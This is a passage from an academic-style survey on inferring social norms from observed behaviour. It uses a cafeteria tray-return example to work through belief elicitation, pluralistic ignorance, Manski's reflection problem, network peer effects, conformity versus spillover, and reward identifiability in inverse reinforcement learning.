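One can also assume what people value and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of professional tennis, where it seems reasonable to assume that players want to win. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether servers aim to the receiver's left, right or body. They used match records to estimate how often each kind of serve lands in and how often the server then wins the point, and calculated the best serves given these odds. Against Novak Djokovic, Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game (the run of points in which one player serves) from 71% to 91.5%, as long as Djokovic did not adapt.

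Anderson and colleagues tested 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface in tennis, and found that servers fell short of their best strategy in every one. They then estimated which beliefs would make the actual serves sensible for someone who wanted to win. These beliefs differed from the measured odds, and the researchers conclude that servers misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths, rather than being unable to work out a good strategy.

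The beliefs that researchers recover from tennis serves depend on how far ahead they assume servers plan. In the records, Nadal won about 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. The beliefs implied by his serves would have him winning only 64% of those games if he was planning for the whole game, but 81% if he was thinking only about the current point.

The assumption about the goal is also open to dispute. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses data from the same source but assumes that players maximise perfectly and lets their goal vary. In this model, players may enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with a serve that the opponent fails to return. Dupuy estimates that 119 of 151 players put extra value on winning rallies, though the estimate is statistically significant for only 76 of them. These players serve more cautiously than they would if they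 cared only about winning. Without this taste, a player's chance of winning a match would rise by about 2.4 percentage points.

Dupuy studies how much risk servers take and Anderson and colleagues study where they aim, so both findings can be true. But one explains play that hurts a server's chances of winning by an unusual taste, and the other by a mistaken belief. If even tennis players want something besides winning, it's hard to see how the visitor could know what diners want from lunch, which is also what the visitor was trying to discover.

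### Finding something that changes only beliefs

An exclusion restriction requires less knowledge. Suppose people at neighbouring tables are sometimes in a hurry, and hurried people seldom scold anyone. Assume their hurry affects how likely a diner thinks a reproach is, but not the diner's tastes, the strength of any norm or how much a reproach would hurt. The log-odds of returning a tray are then *c* + *hp*, where *c* combines the taste and the norm, and *h* is how much a reproach would hurt. The only term that changes with the neighbours' hurry is *p*, the probability the diner gives to a reproach.

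| Neighbours | Trays returned | Log-odds | Believed chance of a reproach |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a great hurry | 35% | −0.61 | 0 (assumed correct) |
| In some hurry | 71% | 0.89 | 15% (inferred) |
| Relaxed | 80% | 1.39 | 20% (assumed correct) |

If diners judge the two extreme cases correctly, those cases give *c* = −0.61 and *h* = 10. The middle case then implies that diners believe the chance of being scolded is (0.89 + 0.61) / 10, or 15%. If neighbours in some hurry actually scold only 10% of the people who leave trays, diners overestimate the risk.

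The visitor can also test whether diners' beliefs are correct without assuming that they are correct in any of the cases. The middle log-odds lie three-quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest, so the middle belief must lie three-quarters of the way between the other two. The actual rates of reproach are 0, 10% and 20%. The middle rate is only halfway between the others, so diners must be wrong about at least one case.

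Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, prove results of this kind for firms and other players who respond to one another over time, and apply them to retail chains deciding where to open stores. A rival's existing stores help to predict where it will expand, but they assume that those stores do not directly affect a chain's own profit from a new store. They also assume that chains predict their rival correctly in markets near its existing stores, and find that predictions elsewhere are biased. An, Hu and Xiao (2021), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, study the related problem of a person planning alone, whose uncertain beliefs are about their own future circumstances rather than a rival.

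This approach has two weaknesses for norms. It separates the fear of a reproach from everything else, but *c* still combines the taste with the norm. The exclusion restriction may also be false for the people the visitor is looking for, because on Bicchieri's account a norm's effect on a person depends on what that person thinks others do and expect. Anything that changes beliefs about other people's reactions may therefore change the norm's effect too. For example, a diner may infer from a rushed room that nobody there expects trays back, and the norm then has less effect on the diner.

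### Asking people what they expect

Manski concludes that economists should measure expectations by asking people for probabilities. The visitor could ask each diner, "Of 100 people who leave a tray here, how many get told off?" Suppose 60% of those who answer "none" return their trays, and 80% of those who answer "20" do. Their log-odds of returning a tray are 0.41 and 1.39. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the certainty of being told off adds 0.98 / 0.2, or about 4.9, to the log-odds, and the taste and the norm together add 0.41.

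However, diners who take the rule seriously may also be more likely to think that others enforce it. They would then return more trays for both reasons, and the visitor would overestimate the effect of fear.

Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, dealt with this problem in an experiment on a representative panel of the Dutch population. They analysed 377 proposers and 335 responders in an ultimatum game over 1,000 points, worth €10. Proposers chose among eight divisions, of which the closest to equal were offers of 450 and 550 points. Responders said in advance which of the eight they would accept. After choosing, proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept or reject each offer.

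Bellemare and colleagues then estimated a model in which people may dislike having less than the other player, having more, or both. The model allows these tastes to be related to how optimistic a person is that an offer will be accepted. They tested its predictions on another 260 people, whom they had left out of the estimation. These people played the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, so beliefs about acceptance don't matter.

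Proposers' beliefs were far from correct. The table compares actual acceptance rates with the model's estimates of what a typical person in its reference group believed they were. Earnings are the actual or believed acceptance rate multiplied by the points the proposer would keep, rounded.

| Offer | Actual acceptance | Expected earnings | Believed acceptance | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
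| 150 | 15% | 130 | 31% | 260 |
| 300 | 32% | 220 | 42% | 290 |
| 450 | 93% | 510 | 54% | 300 |
| 550 | 91% | 410 | 59% | 260 |

At the actual rates, a selfish proposer would clearly do best by offering 450. At the believed rates, 450 is barely better than 300, and 550 is worse than both. Yet 53% of proposers offered 550. A proposer with these beliefs would need a reason besides money to offer that much.

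This helps to explain why a version of Bellemare and colleagues' model that assumed correct beliefs predicted that 67.1% of dictators would give nothing. The version based on stated beliefs predicted 6.9%, and the actual share was 7.3%. Self-interest could account for too many of the ultimatum offers when the model assumed that proposers had knowledge they lacked.

The same offers also came from different motives. Bellemare and colleagues used their estimates to simulate the choices of four groups of men without jobs. All four mostly made nearly equal offers in the ultimatum game. But young, highly educated men did so mainly because they expected responders to refuse lower offers, while older men with little education did so because they disliked unequal outcomes. An observer who saw only the offers would have judged both groups equally fair.

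The beliefs were hard to measure. Proposers gave lower chances of acceptance when asked about acceptance than when asked about rejection. The model assumes that the two wordings distort answers equally in opposite directions, which the answers cannot confirm. The study also separates beliefs from a concern for equality but does not show where that concern comes from. A person who likes equal outcomes and one who follows a norm of sharing equally could both reject an unequal division, and the model would describe both as averse to inequality. Bellemare and colleagues also acknowledge that other models of fairness preferences might fit their data equally well.

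### When a group is wrong about itself

Diners may do what they think others expect of them even though the others don't expect it. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a rule but each believes that most of the others accept it. In a well-known study, *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, Prentice and Miller (1993) found that students at Princeton University were less comfortable with the drinking habits on campus than they believed the average student was.

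To see what this does to the visitor's count, suppose that the log-odds of returning a tray are

−0.61 + 2.5*m*

where *m* is the share of the other diners who, in a diner's opinion, disapprove of leaving trays. In two cafeterias, everyone believes that share to be 80%. The second term is then 2.0, and 80% return their trays in both. In one cafeteria, 80% of diners really do disapprove. In the other only 10% do. The difference has no effect on the count, because conduct depends on the believed share and not on the true one.

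The mistake can last because each diner returns their own tray reluctantly but takes the others' compliance as a sign of approval.

On Bicchieri's account, the second cafeteria has a norm, because diners know the rule and are willing to follow it given what they believe about one another. On the account of Brennan and his co-authors, it has no norm, because few diners hold the matching attitude. This is the reverse of their swimming pool example, in which everyone held the attitude and nobody complied.

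Preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), means misrepresenting what one wants because of how others might react. It often accompanies pluralistic ignorance but does not require anyone to be mistaken. Diners may suspect that most of the others are pretending too, and still return their trays because none of them wants to be the first to be reproached. People may even scold others to make their own support look sincere, so a diner who loudly tells off another for leaving a tray may want to leave their own.

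Watching diners when they are alone would not distinguish the two cafeterias. If diners return trays only because of what others might think, both groups would return 35% of trays in an empty room. The groups would differ if everyone learned the true share of disapproval. Nothing would change in the first cafeteria, while in the second the log-odds would fall to −0.36 and only 41% would return their trays. Kuran similarly argues that communist governments in Eastern Europe collapsed suddenly in 1989 because people who had supported them in public discovered how many others also opposed them.

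Experiments can deliberately cause such a change in expectations. A survey can sometimes detect the error without changing anyone's expectations, by asking people what they think and what they believe others think. In the second cafeteria, 10% would say that they disapprove of leaving trays, but on average they would guess that 80% of the others do. This works only if diners answer honestly, and those who hide their views from one another may also hide them from an interviewer.

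## Inferring norms from how members of a group behave

People who follow the same norm tend to behave alike, so the visitor might look for norms by comparing groups. Suppose the accountants in a company cafeteria return their trays on 16 of the 20 working days in a month, and the engineers on only 8. The accountants may have a norm that the engineers lack. Or they may be tidier or sit closer to the tray station, which could explain the difference even if colleagues had no influence on one another. The visitor therefore has to establish that colleagues influence one another before asking whether that influence is a norm.

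### The reflection problem

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, examines what behaviour can show about influence within a group. An *endogenous social effect* exists if a person's tendency to do something depends on how common it is in their reference group, the set of people whose conduct affects theirs. Researchers have called such effects peer influence, contagion, conformity and social norms, among other things. The usual way to describe them is the linear-in-means model:

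y = βE(y|x) + z′γ + u

Here y is a person's behaviour, such as the number of days a month on which a diner returns the tray. The attributes x, such as the diner's department, define the reference group, and E(y|x) is the group's average behaviour. The traits z affect behaviour directly, and z′γ is the sum of the traits, each multiplied by its effect. The remainder, u, averages zero for any values of x and z. If β is 0.5, a rise of one day in the group's average raises the number of days on which each member returns the tray by half a day.

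The difficulty appears when one averages both sides of the equation over the group. This gives E(y|x) = βE(y|x) + E(z|x)′γ and therefore, as long as β is not 1,

E(y|x) = E(z|x)′γ / (1 − β)

The group's average behaviour is thus a multiple of what its average traits would produce on their own. Manski calls this difficulty the reflection problem because the average that supposedly influences the members also reflects them.

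Suppose each department has its own block of tables, so a diner's distance from the station depends only on their department. The visitor finds that for every ten metres closer a department sits, its members return their trays on two more days a month. Since everyone in a department has the same z, this slope of 2 equals γ/(1 − β). It fits β = 0 and γ = 2, where closeness adds both days and colleagues have no influence, but also β = 0.5 and γ = 1, where closeness adds one day and colleagues' improved behaviour adds the other. Any β except 1 fits if γ = 2(1 − β).

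If the manager moved a single accountant ten metres closer, that accountant would return the tray on two more days under the first explanation, but on only one more under the second, because one person hardly changes the average of a large department. Moving the whole department would add two days for each accountant under both explanations.

Manski proves that β also remains unidentified in three other cases:

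- None of the observed traits affects the behaviour. All groups then behave the same on average, so there is no variation in group behaviour for anyone to respond to.
- The traits have the same average in every group. Group behaviour again does not vary.
- The traits determine the reference group, and their group averages are a linear function of the traits themselves. For example, diners might copy people of their own age, while age also affects tidiness directly and all age groups sit equally far from the station on average. The behaviour of a diner's age group then changes in a straight line with age, so the visitor can't separate its effect from that of age.

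Identification requires something in between. Suppose diners from all departments sit throughout the room, but some departments sit closer on average. Putting the formula for the group average back into the model gives

E(y|x, z) = z′γ + [β/(1 − β)]E(z|x)′γ

If sitting ten metres closer adds one day, and having colleagues who sit ten metres closer on average adds another day, then γ is 1 and β/(1 − β) is 1, so β is 0.5. This calculation assumes that the visitor knows the right reference group and that colleagues' closeness affects a diner only through colleagues' behaviour.

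### Not knowing who belongs to the group

A diner may care what their department, their age group or the next table does. Manski shows that a researcher who doesn't already know how people form their reference groups cannot use their behaviour to work this out or to tell whether social effects exist.

Manski's example is a study of school achievement that records each student's ability and ethnicity. The researcher might assume that students follow others of the same ability and ethnicity. Each such group's average achievement already contains everything these two traits can predict, so the data fit a model in which a student's achievement matches the group's average and ability has no direct effect. Alternatively, the researcher might take the reference group to be everyone of the same ethnicity and let both traits affect achievement directly. If the model allows a flexible enough direct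 effect, the same data fit with no group influence. A researcher who overlooks that both models fit may estimate a β close to 1 and wrongly conclude that students copy one another.

Using earlier behaviour doesn't automatically solve the problem. The visitor could assume that diners respond to what their colleagues did last month, which would remove the circular dependence between each person's behaviour and the group's. But if the averages have stopped changing, last month's equals this month's and the reflection problem returns. If they are still changing, the answer depends on the assumed delay, and Manski found that studies typically offered no evidence for the delay they chose. Some assumed that people respond to their contemporaries, some that they respond after a few years, and others that influence passes between generations.

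The model also assumes rational expectations about colleagues' behaviour, meaning that diners know the true average for their group. Blume, Brock and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of Social Interactions*, point out that without some restriction on beliefs about the group, a model of social influence fits any pattern of choices except those that would be inferior whatever the others did.

Manski concludes that evidence from behaviour alone is too weak to support strong conclusions about social effects, and that researchers also need experiments and people's own statements. Economists and sociologists had long disagreed about whether such effects matter much, and Manski thinks the disagreement could continue because the available data could not easily show which side was right.

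### Three reasons for similar behaviour

*Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) takes from Manski's work three kinds of effect that can make members of a group behave alike. With an endogenous effect, a diner returns the tray more often because colleagues do. With a contextual effect, the diner responds to colleagues' characteristics, regardless of what they do with their trays. For example, someone whose colleagues sit near the tray station may return the tray more often because they pass the station when going over to chat. With a correlated effect, colleagues behave alike because they resemble one another or share surroundings, without influencing one another.

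A contextual effect can produce the same data as an endogenous one. In the example where β was 0.5, the average closeness of colleagues' tables added one day. The data would fit equally well if β were zero and closeness added that day through a contextual effect.

The distinction matters if the manager changes how much distance affects behaviour. Suppose new trolleys halve the direct effect of sitting ten metres closer, from one day to half a day. The effect of colleagues' average closeness also falls to half a day if it arises because colleagues influence one another's behaviour, but there is no reason for it to change if it is contextual.

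Endogenous effects depend on what others do, but a norm also involves what others think one should do. Diners may guess this from their companions' characteristics. Someone eating with older colleagues may assume that they disapprove of mess, even without seeing what they do with their trays. A researcher who subtracts contextual effects to isolate the influence of behaviour may therefore subtract part of the norm.

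Correlated effects are harder to rule out because the shared cause may be missing from the data. Blume and colleagues discuss why students from poor neighbourhoods are less likely to finish high school. One explanation is that poor parents have less to invest in their children's education and live near one another, so their children have similar results even though the neighbours have no influence. Another explanation is that the neighbourhood offers discouraging role models. People also choose many of their groups, so tidy diners may sit together because they are tidy.

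For yes-or-no choices, influence can produce large differences between groups whose members are identical. Suppose the log-odds that a diner returns the tray are −2.31 + 4.62*m*, where *m* is the share of diners who do so. If 20% return their trays, the log-odds are about −1.39, which corresponds to a 20% chance of returning the tray, and if 80% do, they are about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance. Two identical cafeterias could therefore settle at 20% and 80%. Manski notes that several such equilibria can help identification, because group behaviour then varies even when traits do not. But to conclude that influence caused the difference, the visitor must be sure that the cafeterias do not differ in any other relevant way, including ways nobody recorded.

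### What friends of friends can reveal

The reflection problem is most severe when people belong to separate groups and everyone in a group influences everyone else, but real circles of friends usually overlap only partly. Suppose Ana's behaviour depends on Ben's and Ben's on Carla's, but Ana and Carla never meet. If Carla gets a longer lunch break and this affects what Ana does with her trays, the effect must have passed through Ben's behaviour.

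The model of Bramoullé and colleagues includes endogenous and contextual effects. Applied to Ana and Ben, and leaving out constants and random parts, it is

y(Ana) = βy(Ben) + γx(Ana) + δx(Ben)

y(Ben) = βy(Carla) + γx(Ben) + δx(Carla)

where x is the length of a person's lunch break and δ is the contextual effect. If we substitute the second equation into the first, Ben's break has an effect of βγ + δ on Ana, and Carla's has an effect of β(βγ + δ). Dividing the second effect by the first gives β.

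Suppose Ana's monthly total rises by 1 day when her own break is ten minutes longer, by 0.8 when Ben's is and by 0.4 when Carla's is. Then β is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, γ is 1 and δ is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Carla's break is an instrument, a variable that changes Ben's behaviour and affects Ana's only through Ben's. This is another exclusion restriction, and it relies on Ana and Carla having no direct link in the network.

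For networks in general, Bramoullé and colleagues use a matrix G that replaces each person's trait with the average among their friends. Applying G twice, written G², gives the average for friends of friends, and the identity matrix I leaves traits unchanged. If none of I, G and G² is a weighted sum of the other two, and βγ + δ is not zero, the data identify the endogenous and contextual effects.

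Closed groups of equal size fail this test. If each person's average includes themselves, friends of friends are the same people as friends, so G² = G. If the average leaves the person out and each group has five members, G² = ¼I + ¾G, because each person makes up a quarter of their friends' friends and their friends make up the rest. In either case, friends of friends provide no new information. Groups of different sizes pass if each person's average excludes themselves. But Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2019) emphasise in *Peer Effects in Networks*, a survey of later work, that this relies on influence being equally strong in small and large groups.

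The condition that βγ + δ is not zero rules out cases where two effects cancel. Suppose Ben's longer break makes him return more trays, which encourages Ana to return more, but the break itself discourages her by the same amount. The data would then look as if nobody influenced anyone. The economist Joshua Angrist used such a case in 2014 to criticise the network method. Bramoullé and colleagues reply that this is a known exception that arises only when the two effects cancel exactly.

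In *Linear Social Network Models*, Blume, Brock and colleagues (2011) add that endogenous and contextual effects may operate through different networks. Ana might copy only Ben, while the lunch breaks of everyone in her department affect her directly. If Ben's break then affects her more than another colleague's, the difference must come from Ben's behaviour. Researchers had usually assumed that both effects shared one network, and so ignored this kind of evidence.

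### The assumptions behind network methods

Network methods require the researcher to know who influences whom. If Ana and Carla meet but the records don't show it, Carla's lunch break may affect Ana directly, which would make the calculation of β wrong. The method assumes a detailed answer to Manski's question about who belongs to the group, and that answer has to come from evidence other than the behaviour.

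The network must also be unrelated to unrecorded causes of the behaviour. Bramoullé and colleagues give the example of popular students, who may make friends with other popular students and also take part in more activities. If popularity is missing from the data, their method gives the wrong answer. The method can allow for unrecorded causes that affect everyone in a network equally, such as a school with many clubs, but only if the network meets a stricter condition. Having two people at least three friendship links apart is enough. The method can't make this allowance in a star network, where one person is friends with everyone and the others have no other friends. People who move between groups provide another kind of evidence, because they take their tastes with them.

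Poor measurement can also make friends appear to influence one another. Bramoullé and colleagues explain that averaging several friends' traits reduces random errors, so the average may be more accurate than the record of a person's own trait. If friends are alike, their average partly stands in for the person's true trait, and a researcher may mistake the effect of that trait for the friends' influence.

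In 2009, Bramoullé and colleagues applied their method to the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health), which asked American school students to name their best friends. They found that students took part in more artistic, sporting and social activities when their friends did. They noted that this could reflect conformity or the pleasure of doing things with friends.

### Conformity and spillover

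*Toward a General Theory of Peer Effects* (Boucher, Rendall and colleagues, 2024) compares two motives that produce the linear-in-means model. Under *spillover*, friends' activity makes one's own activity more rewarding. For example, diners might enjoy the walk to the station more if their friends are walking there too. Under *conformity*, people dislike doing either more or less than their friends.

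Let ȳ be the average behaviour of a person's friends and α everything that motivates the person apart from friends. With spillover of strength *s*, the person's utility is

αy − ½y² + *s*yȳ

where ½y² is the cost of effort, which rises faster as y increases. Utility is highest where its slope with respect to y is zero, so α − y + *s*ȳ = 0 and

y = α + *s*ȳ

With conformity of strength *c*, utility is instead

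αy − ½y² − ½*c*(y − ȳ)²

Its slope is zero when α − y − *c*(y − ȳ) = 0, which gives

y = α/(1 + *c*) + [*c*/(1 + *c*)]ȳ

In both models, the best choice is a linear function of the person's own motivation, α, and their friends' average choice. An observer sees only traits x that contribute to α, so let α = γx. The table compares a spillover model with *s* = 0.5 and γ = 1 to a conformity model with *c* = 1 and γ = 2.

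| | Spillover | Conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of people with friends | x + 0.5ȳ | x + 0.5ȳ |
| Behaviour of people without friends | x | 2x |
| Change if α rises by 1 for everyone with friends | 2 | 1 |

The first row shows that the two models are observationally equivalent for people with friends.

Data on people without friends can help distinguish the two models, because these people have nobody to conform to. Conformity reduces the effect of a person's own traits by pulling them towards the group, while spillover leaves that effect unchanged. In the table, a trait that adds 1 to the behaviour of people with friends adds 2 for people without friends under conformity, but only 1 under spillover. The economists Vincent Boucher and Bernard Fortin suggested this comparison in 2016, and Boucher and colleagues put it into practice.

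The last row shows why the difference matters. Bramoullé and colleagues explain that researchers often expect a change affecting everyone to grow as people respond to one another. This happens under spillover, where an initial rise of 1 becomes 2. But under conformity, the final rise equals the increase in motivation, because people care only about the gap between themselves and their friends, and that gap doesn't change when everyone moves together.

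### Ten activities among American students

Boucher and colleagues used Add Health data from 1994–95 on more than 70,000 students in 134 schools. Students could name up to five male and five female friends from their school, and 14–15% reported none. Boucher and colleagues allowed both motives to operate at once and estimated how much each contributes to a student's response to friends. The estimate for conformity is also the proportion by which having friends reduces the effect of a student's own traits. For drinking it is 0.64, so the traits of students with friends have 36% of the effect they have for students without friends.

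They also estimate from the data which friends matter most. In the last column below, 1 means that students respond to their friends' average. Higher numbers mean that the most active friends have more weight, and lower numbers mean that the least active do.

| Activity | Spillover | Conformity | Which friends matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grades | 0.32 | 0.06 | 371.8 |
| Social clubs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
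| Self-esteem | 0.28 | 0.01 | 22.3 |
| Risky behaviour | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Exercise | 0.21 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| Study effort | 0.02 | 0.34 | 3.9 |
| Fighting | −0.08 | 0.12 | 73.5 |
| Smoking | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Drinking | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.4 |
| Trouble at school | 0.19 | 0.11 | −386.0 |

Spillover is clearly stronger for grades, self-esteem and exercise, while conformity is clearly stronger for risky behaviour, study effort, smoking and drinking. Boucher and colleagues also attribute club participation mainly to spillover, but their estimates for spillover and conformity are equal. They write that the friends who fight least have the most influence on fighting, although their estimate of 73.5 implies that those who fight most do. The estimates for trouble at school are too imprecise to show which motive is stronger. An earlier version, *Towards a General Theory of Peer Effects* (Boucher,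 Rendall and colleagues, 2023), put these estimates at 0.29 for spillover and 0.00 for conformity.

If the aim is to maximise students' total utility, the two motives call for different policies. Under spillover, students do too little because they ignore the benefit to their friends. If only the average friend matters, the best policy is to subsidise everyone. But for grades, nearly all the influence comes from the best-performing friend, so Boucher and colleagues calculate that most of the subsidy should go to the top student in each circle of friends, even if that student's grades are low by general standards.

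When students conform to their friends, a student who does more raises the standard for those friends. This helps those who do more than their own friends and hurts those who do less. The best policy therefore subsidises some students and taxes others. Boucher and colleagues find that this policy is more likely to tax students at the centre of a network, because their friends tend to be less active.

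### How much isolated people can show

The comparison works only if a given trait would affect isolated students and students with friends equally without peer influence. Boucher and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a strong assumption. Suppose spillover is the only motive, but age affects isolated students twice as much as others because they have fewer distractions. The method would wrongly attribute the difference to conformity.

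Some students who seem isolated may also have friends whom the survey missed, perhaps at another school. If they conform to those friends, their own traits affect their behaviour less than they would if the students were truly isolated, and the method underestimates conformity. It also matters which students are counted as isolated. Bramoullé and colleagues cite another study of Add Health in which isolated students made up 23% of the sample.

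When Boucher and colleagues repeated part of their analysis without isolated students, they found broadly similar but less precise results about which friends matter. This check cannot test the division between spillover and conformity, because estimating that division requires isolated students.

Even perfectly comparable isolated people would leave some motives unidentified. Bramoullé and colleagues show that one can add any function of other people's behaviour to a person's utility without changing that person's choices. When *c* is 1, the conformity utility above multiplies out to

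αy − y² + yȳ − ½ȳ²

The last term doesn't depend on the person's own behaviour, so removing it changes no choice. The remaining terms describe someone who enjoys joining in with friends but finds effort more unpleasant in their company, perhaps because it interrupts the conversation. This person doesn't mind being different, yet behaves like a conformist both with friends and alone. The best policy may still differ between the two, because it depends on how people value what others do. The benevolent diner and the norm follower in the earlier prisoner's dilemma also differed only over something they could not choose.

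*Heterogeneity in peer effects for binary outcomes* (Lambotte, 2025) proposes tests of whether the conformity or the spillover model fits data on yes-or-no choices, such as whether to return a tray. The tests allow the strength of influence to differ between the two actions.

A finding of conformity would still not establish a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because people may copy their friends without believing their friends think they *should*. Boucher and colleagues use "social norm" for the level of activity among a person's friends that influences that person, even when the motive is spillover. Their results therefore bear on how people respond to others' behaviour, but they did not measure the normative expectations behind it.

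### Copying others to learn from them

A newcomer who sees everyone carrying trays across the room may conclude that the staff don't clear tables. The newcomer then copies them because they seem better informed, without caring whether the others approve.

In a simple version, a diner has a personal estimate *e* of how often returning the tray is worthwhile and averages it equally with what friends do:

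y = 0.5*e* + 0.5ȳ

This is the linear-in-means model again, and it gives the same choices as conformity with *c* equal to 1. Comparing isolated diners with others doesn't distinguish learning from conformity. A diner without friends relies entirely on their own estimate, so a trait that affects behaviour only through that estimate has twice as much effect on isolated diners as on others, just as it does under conformity. Some of what Boucher and colleagues count as conformity in smoking or drinking could therefore be students learning from their friends.

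Orzach (2026), in *Conformity Concerns*, models people who act one after another. Each person has a private clue about a common fact, such as how safe alcohol is, and a personal taste for drinking. They want to choose what suits them, but also want others to think their tastes are typical. At first, nobody knows how safe alcohol is or how much people like it on average. When someone drinks a lot, observers can't tell whether that person thinks alcohol is safe or just likes it. Orzach also applies the model to attitudes in Saudi Arabia towards women working outside the home, where the unknown fact is the economic benefit of that work and the unknown taste is what other people think of it.

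Suppose each person's consumption is half their clue about safety plus one and a half times their taste, so that average consumption is

0.5 × safety + 1.5 × average taste

Average consumption of 4 fits a safety level of 2 and an average taste of 2, but also a safety level of 5 and an average taste of 1. Watching more people in the same conditions would not show which explanation is right. But the weight on safety might sometimes rise from 0.5 to 1, for example because students drink differently after their exams. Average consumption would then be 5 under the first explanation and 6.5 under the second. Orzach includes this kind of variation because constant conditions provide too few restrictions to identify both unknowns. An outside observer could use it too, but would need to know how the weights change.

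Field and laboratory experiments confirm that learning is a motive for copying. In *Understanding Peer Effects in Financial Decisions*, Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues worked with a brokerage to measure separately how investors are influenced by what they learn from a peer's decision to buy an asset and by the peer's owning it. Both substantially influenced investment. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues), some participants saw a set of data and others saw the same data plus other people's past choices. The second group chose the best action more often, although the choices contained no additional information about which action was best. The visitor therefore can't rule out this motive by showing that the other diners know nothing the newcomer doesn't, because they may have made better use of the same facts.

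In Orzach's model, behaviour becomes less informative as the wish to seem typical grows. In the simplest case, everyone knows the common fact and the average taste, and both are set to zero. A person with taste *v* then chooses

*v* × [1 + √(1 − 4κ)] / 2

where κ is the strength of the wish to seem typical. People follow their tastes fully when κ is zero and act on 80% of them when κ is 0.16. At 0.25, they act on half. Above that level, everyone suddenly makes the same choice whatever their taste, because each person's behaviour is already so close to the average that moving all the way costs little and hides how they differ.

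When people are also uncertain about the common fact and the average taste, Orzach shows that the same threshold determines whether they ever learn the truth. Above it, they eventually stop acting on what they privately know or want. Someone who has discovered that alcohol is dangerous still drinks as much as the others, for fear that drinking less would suggest an unusual taste. From then on, neither the group nor the visitor watching them can learn anything more about the common fact or the average taste from how people behave.

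## Inferring norms from sequences of actions

Diners may return their trays because they dislike a later consequence of leaving them behind, such as drinking coffee opposite a dirty tray, or because they follow a rule against the act itself. A visitor who follows diners from lunch to coffee and on to the next day's lunch sees both the act and its consequences, and might hope to work out which of them the diners object to.

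### Two fields with the same problem

Economists and computer scientists have both tried to recover what people value from sequences of choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could work out the cost function an optimal controller was minimising by watching the system it controlled.

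In econometrics the subject became dynamic discrete choice, which John Rust used in 1987 to model the replacement of bus engines. Economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of a cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax had been high for so long that past data held little evidence of how people would respond to a lower one, so researchers estimated what car owners value and calculated their response from those estimates.

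The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, partly to study how people and animals learn and partly to train machines from demonstrations. In the largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

The two fields explain randomness in behaviour differently. Dynamic discrete choice keeps the logit model's random part, which the person knows and the observer doesn't. In the most common form of IRL, people get a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices over the options. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that when the scales match, both models give the same choice probabilities in every situation. They are therefore observationally equivalent, and no record of behaviour can show whether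 a diner who sometimes leaves a tray had a private reason that day or just likes variety.

### From rewards to behaviour

Let *s* be a situation, *a* an action, r(*s*, *a*) the reward and p(*s′*|*s*, *a*) the transition law. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The model has three equations:

Q(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + β Σ p(*s′*|*s*, *a*) V(*s′*)

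V(*s*) = ln Σ exp[Q(*s*, *a*)]

π(*a*|*s*) = exp[Q(*s*, *a*)] / Σ exp[Q(*s*, *a′*)]

The first sum runs over the situations that may come next, and the other two run over the available actions. Q is the value of taking an action now and behaving as usual afterwards, and V is the value of being in a situation before choosing an action. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the soft Bellman equation, which determines V from the rewards. The third equation, the softmax policy, is the logit model with Q in place of utility, so the log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the difference between their Qs.

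Suppose the tray station is next to the exit, so that returning a tray is no trouble. At the end of lunch a diner returns the tray or leaves it. The diner then has coffee, either at a clear table or facing the tray, and the next step is another lunch. The visitor sees 73% of diners return their trays, which means log-odds of 1. With β = 0.9,

1 = [r(return) − r(leave)] + 0.9 × [V(clear table) − V(facing tray)]

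The same lunch follows either coffee, so the second bracket is just the difference between the rewards of the two coffees. Here are two ways to satisfy the equation:

| | Returning the tray | Leaving the tray | Coffee at a clear table | Coffee facing the tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule about the act | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference about the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.11 |

The dislike of the sight must be 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, because the sight comes a step later and diners discount it. Both rows predict that 73% of diners return their trays at every lunch. A mixture, such as a penalty of 0.5 on the act and a dislike of 0.56 for the sight, predicts the same.

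### How much the data leave open

With |S| situations and |A| actions in each, there are |S||A| rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the observer learns only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each situation. The tray example has three situations, and only lunch offers a choice. There are four rewards and one independent probability, so the shortfall is three, again one per situation.

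A general result describes everything that fits. If a reward function r produces the observed policy, then so does

r*ₕ*(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + β Σ h(*s′*) p(*s′*|*s*, *a*) − h(*s*)

for any function h that gives each situation a number. Ng and colleagues described this change in 1999, and computer scientists call it potential shaping. It works like a loan. An action that leads to situation *s′* earns h(*s′*), discounted by one step, and the person pays h(*s′*) back on arrival. In the soft Bellman equation, the change lowers Q by h(*s*) for every action in situation *s*. The differences between actions stay the same, and so do the choices.

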